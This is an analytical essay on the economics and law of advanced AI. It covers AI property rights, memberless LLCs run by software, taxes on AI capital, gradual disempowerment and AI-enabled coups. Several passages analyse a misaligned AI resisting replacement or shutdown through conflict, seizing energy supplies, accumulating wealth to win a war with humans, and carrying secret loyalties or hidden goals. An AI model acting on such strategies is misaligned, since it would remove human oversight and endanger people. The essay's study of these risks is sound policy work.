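Surprisingly, almost perfect transparency isn't enough to preserve human consumption. In this third case, buyers see how many copies a machine made, but with some measurement error. Suppose the error is never more than 0.1 and is rarely close to that limit. If errors follow a triangular distribution, a machine that makes 5% too many copies has a 12.5% chance of a reading too high to be explained by measurement error alone. If buyers scrap all its copies whenever that happens, the type becomes less common, since 1.05 × 0.875 is about 0.92. A machine that makes only 1% too many has just a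 0.5% chance of such a reading, and 1.01 × 0.995 is about 1.005, so its type spreads. Better measurement makes the undetected excess smaller but doesn't eliminate it, and Ely and Szentes prove that the only stable outcome is the one with no human consumption.

The proof depends on large errors being rarer than small ones. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, the machine with a 1% excess would be detected 5% of the time, and strict scrapping would be enough to stop it. More importantly, nobody in the model can change a machine's software. A real company could install a checked master copy on every new machine, so copying errors would never pass to the next generation. A government could also notice that electricity use was rising while people had less and less. The model is best read as a warning about letting machines pass on their own software unchecked, because market prices alone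 wouldn't correct the errors.

Unreliable measurement can also do harm without any copying. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a "Hollow Economy" in which AI agents pursue measured targets and take shortcuts that nobody checks. Digital activity is high, and wealth on paper may be too, but infrastructure decays and then fails suddenly. The paper's examples include Zillow Offers, a house-buying business that collapsed in 2021 after its pricing algorithm systematically overvalued homes.

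### Whether owners stay in charge

Scott Alexander's blog post *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) is an early statement of the wider worry. He imagines a battery company that replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with machines, each time to raise profits. An algorithm-run fund then buys the company, which now sells batteries only to other automated firms. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep growing without serving anybody. In his simplest example, a mining company sells steel to a robot maker and buys its robots, and the two expand forever.

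Alexander himself raised the main objection, which is that people founded and funded the first companies, so people should be the "stockholders of last resort" behind every chain of firms that own other firms. He thought a closed loop could form only by accident, or because each layer of companies served the one below it slightly imperfectly. If each of a hundred layers passed on 99% of its owners' purposes, about 37% of the original purposes would remain. He didn't expect this to happen, because he thought superintelligence would probably arrive before anyone could build such an economy.

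The economist Robert Murphy replied in FEE's *No, Robot Overlords Will Not Take Over* (2016) that robots can't multiply without iron ore, and people own the mines. To pay for the ore, a firm has to supply something the mine owners value. He argues that the firm's prices therefore ultimately depend on human customers, however many machines are involved along the way.

A reader of Murphy's blog asked what would stop very productive robots from lawfully buying the land and the ore. In *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016), Murphy answered that this could happen only if some owner deliberately released robots from human commands. He didn't consider that a threat to humanity. But one owner's decision can affect people who never agreed to it, because the released robots could bid up the price of energy for everyone who has to buy it.

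Suppose the law let a machine-run fund own property with no human beneficiary, and the fund started with 1% of all wealth. If it reinvested a 20% annual return while people spent all their income, it would be as rich as all of them together in about 25 years. At a 5% return, this would take about 94 years. The fund couldn't force anybody to sell land, and anyone who kept theirs would probably gain as the price rose. People who sold would give up that protection, and those short of money would be the most likely to sell.

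Murphy's objection shows that a machine economy can't arise from buying and selling alone, since an owner must give up control, sell or fail to notice what the machines are doing. That makes the extreme case with no human beneficiaries less likely, but it does little to help people without property. In the energy example, the price rises to 3 even if human owners control every machine and all its spending, because each owner profits by running more machines. A person who owns nothing still can't afford to live at that price.

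### Korinek's three policies

Korinek proposes three long-run responses to the scarcity of things nobody can make more of. The first is a regular subsistence income. In the energy example, a person with no property earns 1 and needs 3 for energy, so the payment has to be 2. If machines became twice as productive, that energy would cost 6 and the same person would need a payment of 5. A fixed payment of 2 would let them buy only half of what they need. The payment therefore has to follow the price of necessities, which could rise quickly during an intelligence explosion. Korinek notes that technology might also reduce the amount people need.

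Someone has to fund these payments. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), Korinek and Lee Lockwood consider an economy in which autonomous AI systems produce most of the value and absorb a growing share of resources. Taxes on wages and household spending would then raise little. The paper treats taxing the AI systems' capital as a harvesting problem, in which taking more now leaves less to grow. In a simple version, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4%.

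For example, if AI capital of 100 grows by 20% a year, a government could take all the growth and receive 20 every year. If it takes 4% of the capital each year instead, it gets only 4 in the first year, but the capital keeps growing by about 16% a year and annual revenue passes 20 in the twelfth year. People would need other support until revenue grew, and the government would have to be able to collect the tax even once the AI systems were far richer than it was.

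Korinek's second policy is to reserve resources for people. If everyone had a right to one unit of energy a year, they could live on it whatever the market price was, and nobody would have to keep adjusting a payment. He calls these restricted property rights. The obvious restriction is a ban on permanent sale, since anyone who sold their right would have to buy energy at the price machines pay. The ban would reduce output, because the reserved energy would produce three times as much in a machine.

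The third policy is to steer technology. Governments could support tools that make people more productive. But in the energy example, a person would have to produce as much as a machine to earn a full living, and keep up as machines improved. Steering machines towards resources that people don't need, such as sunlight collected in space, might work for longer. Machines could then multiply without raising the price of food, as long as running them in space stayed cheaper than buying land and energy on Earth.

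## Property, contracts and legal status for AI systems

Korinek's policies assume that governments can decide what machines may own. Under present law, an AI system owns nothing because it is itself the property of whoever made or bought it. An AI agent can order chips and hire electricians, but the contracts belong to the person or company it acts for. Salib and Goldstein (2026) explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the owner may therefore copy, alter or delete the system and keep everything it earns, and that no court will enforce a promise to pay the system itself.

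Software can still control money that it doesn't legally own. *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) explains that anyone with the secret key to some bitcoins can spend them without a bank. The network doesn't check whether the holder is a person, so a program with a key could pay its own server bills. But to own a building or sue a supplier who took the money and delivered nothing, it would need a legal person to act through. Bayern, a law professor, thinks American company law already supplies one.

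### Companies with no human members

His method uses the limited liability company, or LLC, whose members can write almost any rules they like into its operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, sets out the steps:

1. A person forms an LLC and is its only member.
2. The operating agreement makes the output of a program binding on the company.
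3. The agreement also switches off the rule that closes a company with no members. Under the model statute behind more than twenty states' laws, the default limit is 90 consecutive days. New York's is 180 days, or any other period that the agreement provides for.
4. The person resigns as a member.

The AI system is not a legal person, but it now makes all the decisions for the company, which is a legal person and can still own property, sign contracts and sue.

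In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018), another law professor, doubts the third step. He cites the lawyer Matthew Scherer, who reads both statutes as allowing a company to go without members only briefly. Bayern has another version that avoids this problem. The founder creates two LLCs, puts software in charge of both, makes each company a member of the other, and then resigns from both. Each company still has one member, so the rule about memberless companies never applies. LoPucki accepts that this would work.

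Many lawyers expect courts to find some way to reject the result as absurd. Bayern asks who would bring the case. If a homeowner sells her house to a company run by software and receives the full price, it is hard to see why a court should give her the house back. He also doubts that courts could draw a clear line between a company with no members and one whose only human member has promised by contract never to change the agreement, because he sees little practical difference between them.

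The difference may be small for selling houses but could be large in an emergency, because a human member can break the promise and pay damages, or obey a judge who orders a shutdown. In his summary, Bayern cites no ruling that upholds a memberless company, so his case rests on his reading of the statutes.

Governments would find such companies hard to stop. LoPucki points out that a company can form in one place and do business almost anywhere, while the law of its home state governs its internal affairs, so these companies need only one permissive state. States also compete for the fees companies pay, which supplied more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in the mid-2000s. When LoPucki wrote, most American states didn't ask who owned or controlled the companies they registered. He expects software-run companies to do best in crime, because programs can't be sent to prison.

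In Bayern's more modest example, software runs a network of vending machines, pays people to install and fill them, and checks that the work has been done. LoPucki calls a company like this "self-sufficient" once its profits cover its costs, but he means only that it needs no more money from its founder. The company would stop operating within weeks if the people who fill the machines disappeared. It also lacks independent control of its resources, because a court could seize its assets and a legislature could abolish companies of its type.

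Even so, this would be a lawful way for machines to accumulate property. Murphy argued that machines could acquire property for themselves only if an owner deliberately released them from human commands. Bayern's four steps are a way to do that, and the released company could reinvest its profits indefinitely.

### State laws that deny AI personhood

Several American states have tried to rule out legal personhood for AI. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), an opinion essay against these laws, reports that at least nine states had passed or considered such a law by June 2026. Idaho passed its law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House approved a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, and bills were pending in Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, had challenged Utah's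 law in court, arguing that it breaches the separation of powers.

Legislators have different reasons for denying AI personhood. Oklahoma's sponsor, Cody Maynard, compared AI to a hammer, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood*. He also wants to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents. Washington's bill was a reaction to a city giving a river legal rights, and it lists AI alongside weather and astronomical objects.

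These laws may not affect Bayern's method. A rule that an AI system is not a person leaves the LLC a person, whoever or whatever makes its decisions. The bill in the Missouri House of Representatives excludes AI systems from its definition of "person", but a software-run company could comply without changing anything. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* goes further. It would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them personhood, and BeInCrypto, a trade news site, reports that it would also bar them from holding property or serving as a company's officer, director or manager. The ban on serving in those roles would stop an Ohio company from handing its management to software, but a company formed in another state might still be able to trade there.

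The Regulatory Review mainly objects that none of these laws expires or provides for a scientific review. It suggests that each lapse after ten years unless legislators renew it. That would be sensible for the clauses about consciousness, which scientific findings might contradict. The rule on property depends much less on whether machines feel anything, since companies can own property without feeling anything.

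In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" who could be liable for damage they cause, but the Commission did not take up the idea. Salib and Goldstein have since gone much further, arguing that giving AI systems rights would make humans safer.

### Rights as a way to avoid conflict

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, begin with an AI system that is somewhat misaligned, plans ahead, and is strong enough to have some chance of winning a conflict with people. Its owner wants to replace it, since a system that shares 80% of the owner's goals is worth more than one that shares 40%. The system can expect this and has reason to resist. The law backs the owner, so resisting means fighting the police and perhaps the army. Threats of punishment don't deter the system, because it already expects to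 be deleted.

Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these payoffs:

| | People attack | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, people 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | AI 3,000, people 3,000 |

"Attacking" means permanently disabling the other side, so for people it includes shutting down or retraining the AI system. Like the race between two AI companies, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would have gotten from peace.

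A right not to be deleted is a fragile solution to this. Suppose owners can still make the AI system work for them but must treat it well enough that it gets 1,500 by obeying, which leaves 3,500 for people. The system then does better by obeying than by fighting a war worth 1,000 to it. But if a successful surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there is less to divide. The system still needs more than 1,000 to obey, which leaves people with less than 3,000. They would then do better by leaving the system alone, and a system left alone does better by attacking. Later governments could also take the right away, since it makes their voters somewhat worse off.

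Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. A contract not to destroy each other would be worthless, because no court would survive to enforce it. But courts can enforce small deals. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time, which it could use for its own goals. Suppose each such deal is worth 3 to both sides. After 1,667 deals each has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have won by attacking at the start. The table becomes:

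| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, people 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI trades** | AI 0, people 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

Trading is now the best reply to trading, but attacking is still the best reply to an attack, so each side has to guess what the other will do. With 1,667 expected deals, the AI system should attack if it sees more than about a 0.1% chance that people will. With 2,000 deals, trade is worth 6,000 and that threshold rises to 50%, and with 5,000 deals it is about 91%. The rights therefore make peace possible, but peace is secure only if both sides expect a lot of trade.

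There is some evidence that trade discourages violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite a review in which about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. However, this evidence may not apply to AI systems, which could become thousands of times more capable within a few years and might then no longer need to trade with people.

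### How long the trade has to last

The calculation values a deal ten years from now as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting later gains would generally just mean that more deals were needed. That isn't true if the deals stay the same size. If each deal is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before, even an endless series has a limited total value, which passes 5,000 only if the percentage is below 0.06%. With one deal a day, the limit is a discount of about 20% a year.

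The 20% limit applies to all the reasons for discounting future deals combined, including the chance that the other side attacks or stops needing anything. An AI system that saw a 50% chance each year of no longer needing its human partners would do better to attack, however many deals were on offer. The exact limit depends on invented payoffs, and deals that grew in value could raise it. Unless deals grow fast enough, though, some limit exists, and an intelligence explosion is the kind of event that would make both sides doubt how long trade will last.

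It would also shorten the period in which rights could help. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights make little difference to weak AI systems, which people can control anyway, or to systems so strong that they could win a conflict with almost no losses. They expect the range in between to be wide. If it spans ten doublings of capability at 3.6 months each, AI would pass through it in three years, less time than the EU took to pass its AI Act.

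The model also treats people as one player, but the owner of a misaligned system gets the benefit of replacing it, while everybody shares the risk that it fights back. Rights could therefore benefit people in general but hurt the companies that would lose valuable property. Salib and Goldstein don't expect companies to give obsolete systems bank accounts voluntarily, so a legislature would have to overrule some of the richest firms in the world.

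### Trade with machines that can copy themselves

The argument also depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, which they illustrate with a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees. Hiring an accountant who takes an hour and charges $300 is cheaper, even though the lawyer is faster.

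Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI system's working time is limited even though, unlike a lawyer, it can copy itself, because every copy needs a chip and electricity. They imagine an AI system whose only goal is to find prime numbers. If chips are scarce, it may hire people to maintain its servers, because steering a repair robot would take chip time it could use to find primes.

Suppose an hour of chip time is worth $100 to this system, and a repair takes either an hour of chip time or an hour of a person's work. The system will pay a person up to $100 for the repair, and copying its software doesn't change that, because the copy would need a chip too. But if automated factories can supply extra chip time for $2 an hour, the system will pay at most $2, however valuable its primes are, because it can add a chip and do both jobs. Cheap copying ends the market for human work only when hardware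 is cheap as well. The trade that is supposed to keep the peace would therefore shrink as machines learned to build chips and power stations without people, just as they also stopped depending on human technicians.

The outlook is worse if machines are short of something people need to live. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI system limited by energy would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve. They hope that a very capable system would solve the shortage, perhaps with fusion reactors, and then be limited by chips again. This could happen, but peace would still depend on machines always being short of something people can do without.

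People could also sell their land and other resources to AI systems. Salib and Goldstein note that this works only until the systems have bought what they want. Renting would last longer, but an AI system that pays rent has a continuing reason to take the land instead, and only the prospect of losses in a conflict would stop it.

Legal limits on copying would help keep human work valuable. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems the right to reproduce, to improve themselves without oversight, or to keep their activities private. These limits are in tension with the right to make contracts, because an AI system that may rent a second data centre can run the same software there, which amounts to copying itself. To enforce the ban on copying, regulators would have to know what was running on the rented chips, and Salib and Goldstein suggest making AI systems keep records of this.

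### What the rights would let AI systems build up

Property rights would let a moderately strong AI system grow richer, and it could use the money to become strong enough to win a war against humans. A war that people might have won early would then be delayed until they had no chance. Salib and Goldstein recognize this danger and would therefore attach duties to the rights, including bans on buying weapons or political influence. The penalty for a breach would depend on how much power the system could have gained from it, even if nobody had yet been harmed.

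An AI system that owns property has something to lose short of deletion, so courts could fine it or bar it from a market. In this way, the proposal ties AI systems to human institutions more closely than present law does, and gives them a reason to keep human courts running. The tie is weakest for the richest systems, which can best afford the fines and might eventually use the wealth the proposal helps them accumulate to ignore the courts.

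Salib and Goldstein want legislatures to grant the rights early, before AI systems are dangerous, because an early grant would require a sacrifice from people and so show that they mean it. They also reassure readers that people could withdraw the rights after a frightening incident. But rights that are easy to withdraw give an AI system little reason to rely on them. Both aims can be met only if AI systems believe that people would withdraw the rights only from those that broke the rules. After a failed attempt to take over the world, voters might withdraw them from all AI systems.

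### Hanson's case for shared law

Hanson argues that AI systems would keep property law in order to deal with one another. His argument doesn't depend on people being useful to them. If the same law also protected people, seizing human property would weaken the rules that the AI systems' own wealth depended on. An AI system that helped to rob people might later be the weakest party and need those rules for its own protection.

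Shared law would protect people's property quite well if they owned a small share of all wealth, but badly if they owned a large share. Suppose AI systems hold 99% of all wealth and people hold 1%. Taking that 1% is worthwhile for the AI systems only if it adds less than one percentage point to the chance that they later lose everything in fights with one another. If people hold half of all wealth, taking it is worthwhile as long as it adds less than 50 percentage points to that chance.

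But AI systems could keep property law and exclude people from it. Many human societies have enforced contracts among one group while robbing another. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and took all their assets. Foreigners who had lent to those merchants could not recover the money and became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants in general. Hanson's argument predicts this kind of damage, but the damage didn't stop the Inquisition, partly because the people who ordered the seizures were not the people who lost the trade.

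AI systems might also be able to keep promises to each other in ways that people can't. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey for economists, describes research on agents that can read each other's source code. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent could follow the rule "cooperate if the other agent runs this same program, and otherwise don't". Two agents with this rule would cooperate even if they met only once and had no court to enforce the deal. If AI systems came to rely on such methods, they could let human courts decay without endangering their own agreements.

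The protection Hanson describes is therefore strongest if AI systems and people use the same courts, registers and banks, because excluding people would then mean rebuilding all of them. This counts against laws that bar AI systems from owning anything. Such a ban slows their accumulation of wealth, but it also leaves them with no stake in property law.

### Registration and liability

Whatever rights AI systems have, other people need to know whom they are dealing with. Hadfield and Koh point out that a company must register before it can sue or be sued in a state's courts. No comparable register exists for AI agents. Hadfield and Koh consider two ways to make somebody answerable for what an agent does.

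One option is to register every agent to a person or company that is liable for all its actions. This would keep AI systems tied to human owners, and a memberless company could not use an agent unless some person or ordinary company vouched for it. But the law rarely holds people liable for things they could neither foresee nor prevent. An owner who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" may have little idea how it will do so. Hadfield and Koh think legislators may need to write new liability rules for such cases.

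The alternative is to make the agent a legal person, as the law did with corporations, and require it to have assets that a court can seize. Suppose an agent with $50,000 causes $2 million of damage. Its victims would recover 2.5% of their losses, and the company that deployed the agent might owe nothing, which is the evasion Oklahoma's sponsor fears. A rule could require each agent to carry insurance or hold a minimum amount of capital, but then the law would be making AI systems accumulate wealth of their own, even if a court could still seize it.

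Reputation could partly replace liability, since an agent that breaks a contract would find fewer partners, but only if the records are reliable. Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which cooperation always breaks down among participants that can tamper with their records and expect to be around for a long time. An AI system could also discard a bad record by starting again as a new copy, unless the register tracked the underlying model as well as each agent.

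Hadfield and Koh also raise the possibility of requiring licences, like those that doctors and lawyers need, for agents that work in finance, law or critical infrastructure. Some agents might be allowed to trade only on approved platforms, and others might be too dangerous to admit to any market. Licensing would tie AI systems to human institutions, whoever owned them, as long as people could close the markets those systems needed. Hadfield and Koh offer most of this as questions for economists and do not estimate what it would cost.

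### A boundary between AI and human markets

A government could also limit how much AI agents' dealings with each other affect everyone else. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, describes a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Its permeability is how much it and the human economy affect each other. If it is fully permeable, the AI agents are taking part in the ordinary economy.

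Tomašev and colleagues think the world is heading this way by default. No single company or government sets how permeable the boundary is, because each firm that connects its agents to ordinary banks and shops makes it a little more permeable. A firm that held back alone would lose business without making anyone much safer.

The main worry is contagion. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs helped wipe about $1 trillion off the value of American shares within minutes, faster than people could react. AI agents negotiating over everything from hotel rooms to electricity could cause similar crashes in many more markets. Another concern is that some people will have more capable agents than others, since early studies suggest these agents negotiate better deals for their users.

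One remedy Tomašev and colleagues suggest is a separate currency for AI agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. Suppose agents hold the equivalent of $100 billion in this currency, and the rules allow at most $1 billion a day to leave. If the agents' markets collapse, at most 1% of those holdings can reach human markets that day, which gives regulators time to decide what to do. The people and companies behind the agents would still lose money, and fear of being unable to withdraw it might set off a run. Complete separation would prevent contagion, but Tomašev and colleagues point out that a sealed market would be useless because its agents could do nothing for anybody outside it.

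The paper proposes the boundary for safety and stability, but it would also affect how AI systems accumulate wealth. If the agents' currency bought only computing time, an AI system could become very rich inside the market without being able to outbid people for farmland or energy. Officials who controlled the exchange could see large transfers and stop them. In a fully permeable economy, an AI system could use its earnings to buy anything for sale and hold what it bought through a memberless company.

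The exchange controls work only while AI systems need things from outside, which today include all their chips and electricity. If robots inside the boundary could mine, build and repair everything the AI systems needed, the market could keep growing with the exchange closed, and closing it would mainly cut people off from what the machines produced.

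## What happens when institutions no longer depend on people

Exchange controls, taxes on AI capital and limits on what AI systems may own require governments that want to protect people. Governments want this partly because they need people to pay taxes, run ministries and serve in the army. Firms also need people as workers and customers. If AI systems filled these roles, officials and executives would have less to lose by ignoring people, even if citizens kept their votes and legal rights.

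Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence as economies, states and cultures stop depending on human participation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that this could happen without any AI system trying to take influence from people.

### How dependence protects people

80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by a careers advice organisation, sets the argument out in steps. Slightly adapted, they are:

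1. Economies and governments roughly serve human interests. They also produce wars and pollution, but over time they have made people richer and longer-lived.
2. This happens because people vote, choose what to buy, and supply labour and thought that no institution can do without.
3. AI systems start to do that work better or more cheaply, and organisations that use them outcompete the rest.
4. People still vote and shop, but they can no longer back up their demands by refusing to work.
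5. Institutions increasingly follow the targets their AI systems pursue, such as profit or growth, even where these differ from what people want.
6. People have less and less power to correct the difference, perhaps permanently.

Institutions may stop depending on people even if every AI system does what its operator asked. Suppose a bank installs trading software because it earns more than human traders do, and its rivals have to follow. Years later, the board overrules its AI advisers and the share price plummets because the advisers had the better strategy. The board still has the right to overrule them, but doing so gets more and more expensive. This could also happen without an intelligence explosion, since AI that improved slowly for thirty years could replace the same workers.

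*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people also lose every realistic way of regaining their influence. Even then, people could keep formal authority. For example, Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, although the king has no say in what it collects or how the government spends the money.

### The economy, the state and culture

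In the economy, people lose influence as wages fall and firms sell more to other automated firms. This could start before AI can work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that workers will first compete with teams of people and AI. If the people in those teams mostly approve whatever the AI proposes, the work may reflect values that human teams would not have chosen. Competitors will still have to adopt this way of working if it is cheaper.

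Kulveit and colleagues consider three things citizens supply to the state: tax revenue, the security forces and the legal system. A ruler has to worry that soldiers will refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but robots might obey it. Politicians may come to rely on AI systems to advise on bills, draft them and explain existing law. Officials could then understand these systems too poorly to change what the systems do.

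Culture has also depended on people, though less obviously. A society whose customs kept its members from working or raising children would become poorer and weaker than its neighbours, so such customs rarely lasted. If machines do the work, a country can stay rich and strong even if its customs harm its people. Forethought's Tom Davidson accepts this point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, though he doubts much of the rest of the argument.

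AI systems may also produce most of what people read and watch. Davidson replies that people would still be the audience, and that anyone who chose harmful content would visibly do badly and lose status, so others would avoid it. This pressure should work against content that makes people ill or poor, but less well against the idea that politics is best left to AI, because a person who believes this does no worse than their neighbours.

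When people lose influence in one area, it becomes harder for them to correct losses in others. Suppose unemployed voters ask for a tax on AI firms. The firms can spend some of their profits on lobbying, and on AI-made news and films that present the tax as backward. If the tax fails, the firms have more to spend at the next election and the voters have less. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that fixing a problem in one area can make another area's problems worse. If government payments replace wages, for example, people depend even more on the government staying responsive to them.

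### Revenue without workers

A state's budget shows how the pressure weakens. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, start from an accounting equation for the government deficit. Its taxes on wages and profits, as a share of output, come to

revenue = t_L · s + t_K · (1 − s)

where s is the share of output that goes to labour, t_L is the tax rate on wages and t_K is the tax rate on profits.

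In this invented example, output is 100 and the government initially raises 30 in tax, 80% of it from wages. Automation then cuts labour's share of output from 60% to 15%, and AI firms end up earning all the profits.

| | Wages | Profits | Tax from wages | Tax from profits | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60 | 40 | 24 (at 40%) | 6 (at 15%) | 30 |
| After, at the same rates | 15 | 85 | 6 (at 40%) | 12.75 (at 15%) | 18.75 |
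| After, with a higher tax on profits | 15 | 85 | 6 (at 40%) | 24 (at 28%) | 30 |

In the bottom row, AI firms supply 80% of the revenue. To reach that share, the government has to nearly double the tax rate on firms that now earn 85% of all income, while their money is becoming more useful in politics. If the economy grew by 60%, the old rates would bring in 30 again and the government would not need to raise the tax rate, but public services would get a much smaller share of output.

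Now suppose every worker strikes for a month. Before automation, the government loses 2 in wage taxes, and more from idle factories. After automation, it loses 0.5. If four AI firms pay equal shares of the 24 and one leaves, the government loses 6 a year, as much as all the country's workers pay combined.

The government also has less reason to invest in people. If spending $1 on schools raises later wages by $3, a 40% tax brings back $1.20 and the spending pays for itself. If AI has made the same skills less valuable, so that wages rise by only $0.50, the tax brings back $0.20. The government then keeps funding schools only if voters insist on it or officials value education for its own sake.

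Bastani and colleagues estimate the effect of a much smaller change in the European Union. In their main scenario, machines take over another 5% of private-sector tasks and 2.5% of public-service tasks, and output grows by 12%. If public services keep up with demand, the deficit rises by nearly one percentage point of output, almost entirely because income moves from wages to profits, which governments tax more lightly. If governments freeze services, the deficit falls by 1.5 points. So automation need not bankrupt a state, but at today's tax rates it reduces the deficit only if public services shrink as a share of the economy.

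Countries that import their AI have a harder time taxing its profits. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), most of the lasting profit from AI leaves the country as licence fees to foreign owners. Taxes on companies, robots or computing largely miss it. A tax on the licence fees would reach it, if the government were willing to quarrel with the owners and possibly with the country they live in.

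### The comparison with oil-rich states

Some states already rely little on taxing their citizens and get most of their income from a resource such as oil. Political scientists call them rentier states. The "resource curse" is the supposed tendency of such countries to be less democratic and less developed. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the AI version the "intelligence curse".

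*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, says that most citizens of three oil states, Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens. But Saudis have no elected national parliament and can't vote their rulers out. The examples therefore support the narrower claim that a government living on oil may be generous to its citizens without having to answer to them.

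A state's source of revenue doesn't by itself determine whether the state stays accountable. Norway has a great deal of oil money and remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. It was a democracy long before companies struck oil there in 1969, so it already had strong parties, courts and unions to argue over who should control the money. The government puts its oil revenue into a public fund and normally spends only about 3% of the fund's value each year.

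Norway is a weak test of the 80% case, however. Even in the best years, oil has supplied well under half of the government's revenue, and Norwegians still pay tax on their wages. Alaska is a closer match, because for most of three decades it got more than 80% of its general state revenue from oil and had no state income tax. Alaskans still voted governors out of office during that time, but Alaska is part of a larger country whose courts and army aren't funded by Alaskan oil.

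Oil-rich countries that escaped the resource curse, such as Norway, still relied on people to do the government's work. A Norwegian prime minister who cancelled an election would have needed thousands of police officers and officials to go along with it. Oil replaces citizens only as taxpayers, whereas AI could also replace them as soldiers and civil servants, so these countries' success is only partly reassuring.

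Norway's history suggests that it helps to settle who controls the money before most of it arrives. *Position* similarly recommends that governments tax AI early, before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. An early tax could establish the public's claim to the revenue. But it would not make the state need its citizens again, because a state that lives on AI taxes is the kind the paper warns about.

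### Carvalho's account of concentrated wealth

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) describes an unlikely worst case in which economic concentration could break democratic institutions. In this scenario, governments that need growth and fear falling behind China exempt AI firms from rules on land, energy and data, then help to finance and guard them. Cheap capital lets the firms buy up their suppliers and customers, until what Carvalho calls an "AI black hole" has swallowed much of the economy.

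Firms outside the AI industry become dependent on it. Once a company has dismissed its accountants and rebuilt its work around an AI system, the supplier can raise the price and take most of the gain. AI firms could also cut off a company or country that displeased them. Carvalho compares this to a national strike. The power to stop an economy would have passed from its workers to a few suppliers. Income tax revenue would fall just as more people needed welfare, so the government would have to negotiate taxes with the AI firms, which would gain a say in what it funds.

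Carvalho uses history to explain why democracy might not survive. European elites shared wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because they feared riots and strikes. If machines do the work, strikes no longer hurt the owners, and AI surveillance could make riots easier to prevent. He cites research which found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that it helped them suppress further unrest. Without the threat of strikes and riots, elites would have no material reason to pay for public schools, or for the universal basic income that many people expect to replace wages.

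He extends this to "palace households", in which a family converts its car factory to make robots that grow its food and clean its house. Since the family buys and sells nothing, the government has no transactions to tax. This seems far-fetched while the robots still need new chips, because the family would have to buy them and a government could tax the purchases.

People could also become replaceable faster than AI improves. If an AI system writes better code than 85% of programmers, fewer students will learn to program, and the same system might outperform 95% of the next generation. Carvalho notes that cheap AI which anyone could run would weaken AI firms' control over the economy. Owners would still stop depending on workers.

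As one remedy, Carvalho proposes that competition authorities look at how much of the whole economy one person controls. Suppose somebody buys 51% of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51% of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and each of those buys 51% of ten more worth $1 billion each. The buyer now controls companies worth $300 billion but is entitled to only about 30% of their profits, and an authority that checked each market separately might see nothing wrong. Carvalho also proposes choosing some legislators by lot, which would make them harder to buy in advance, and wants democracies outside the United States to build their own AI systems.

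The weakest part of his account is the idea that elites would act together. He expects AI firms to fight any new competition rules, and concedes that citizens may have to rely on rivalry between elite factions. Such rivalry has often protected people, but a faction that needs neither voters nor workers has less reason to seek their support.

### Coups with few accomplices

A small group could also seize power directly. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that this could happen even in an established democracy. Today even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate. Suppose a plot needs twenty officers, each with a 90% chance of agreeing, and a single refusal exposes it. The chance that all twenty agree is about 12%. If machines replace eighteen of them, the chance that the other two agree is 81%.

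Forethought describes three dangers:

- **Open loyalty.** During a crisis, an army buys robots that must follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first.
- **Secret loyalty.** A chief executive has AI systems build a hidden allegiance into their successors, which do the same to theirs, until an army buys one.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people keep the best AI to themselves and use it to plan, design weapons or hack into an army's machines.

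Open and secret loyalties become dangerous only once armies or ministries use the AI systems, but exclusive access to AI could be dangerous earlier. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so hackers might need to control only some of an army's robots. Researchers have built models that hide a goal until they can act on it, which suggests that secret loyalties are possible. Preserving a secret loyalty through several generations of models and hiding it from an army's own tests would be much harder.

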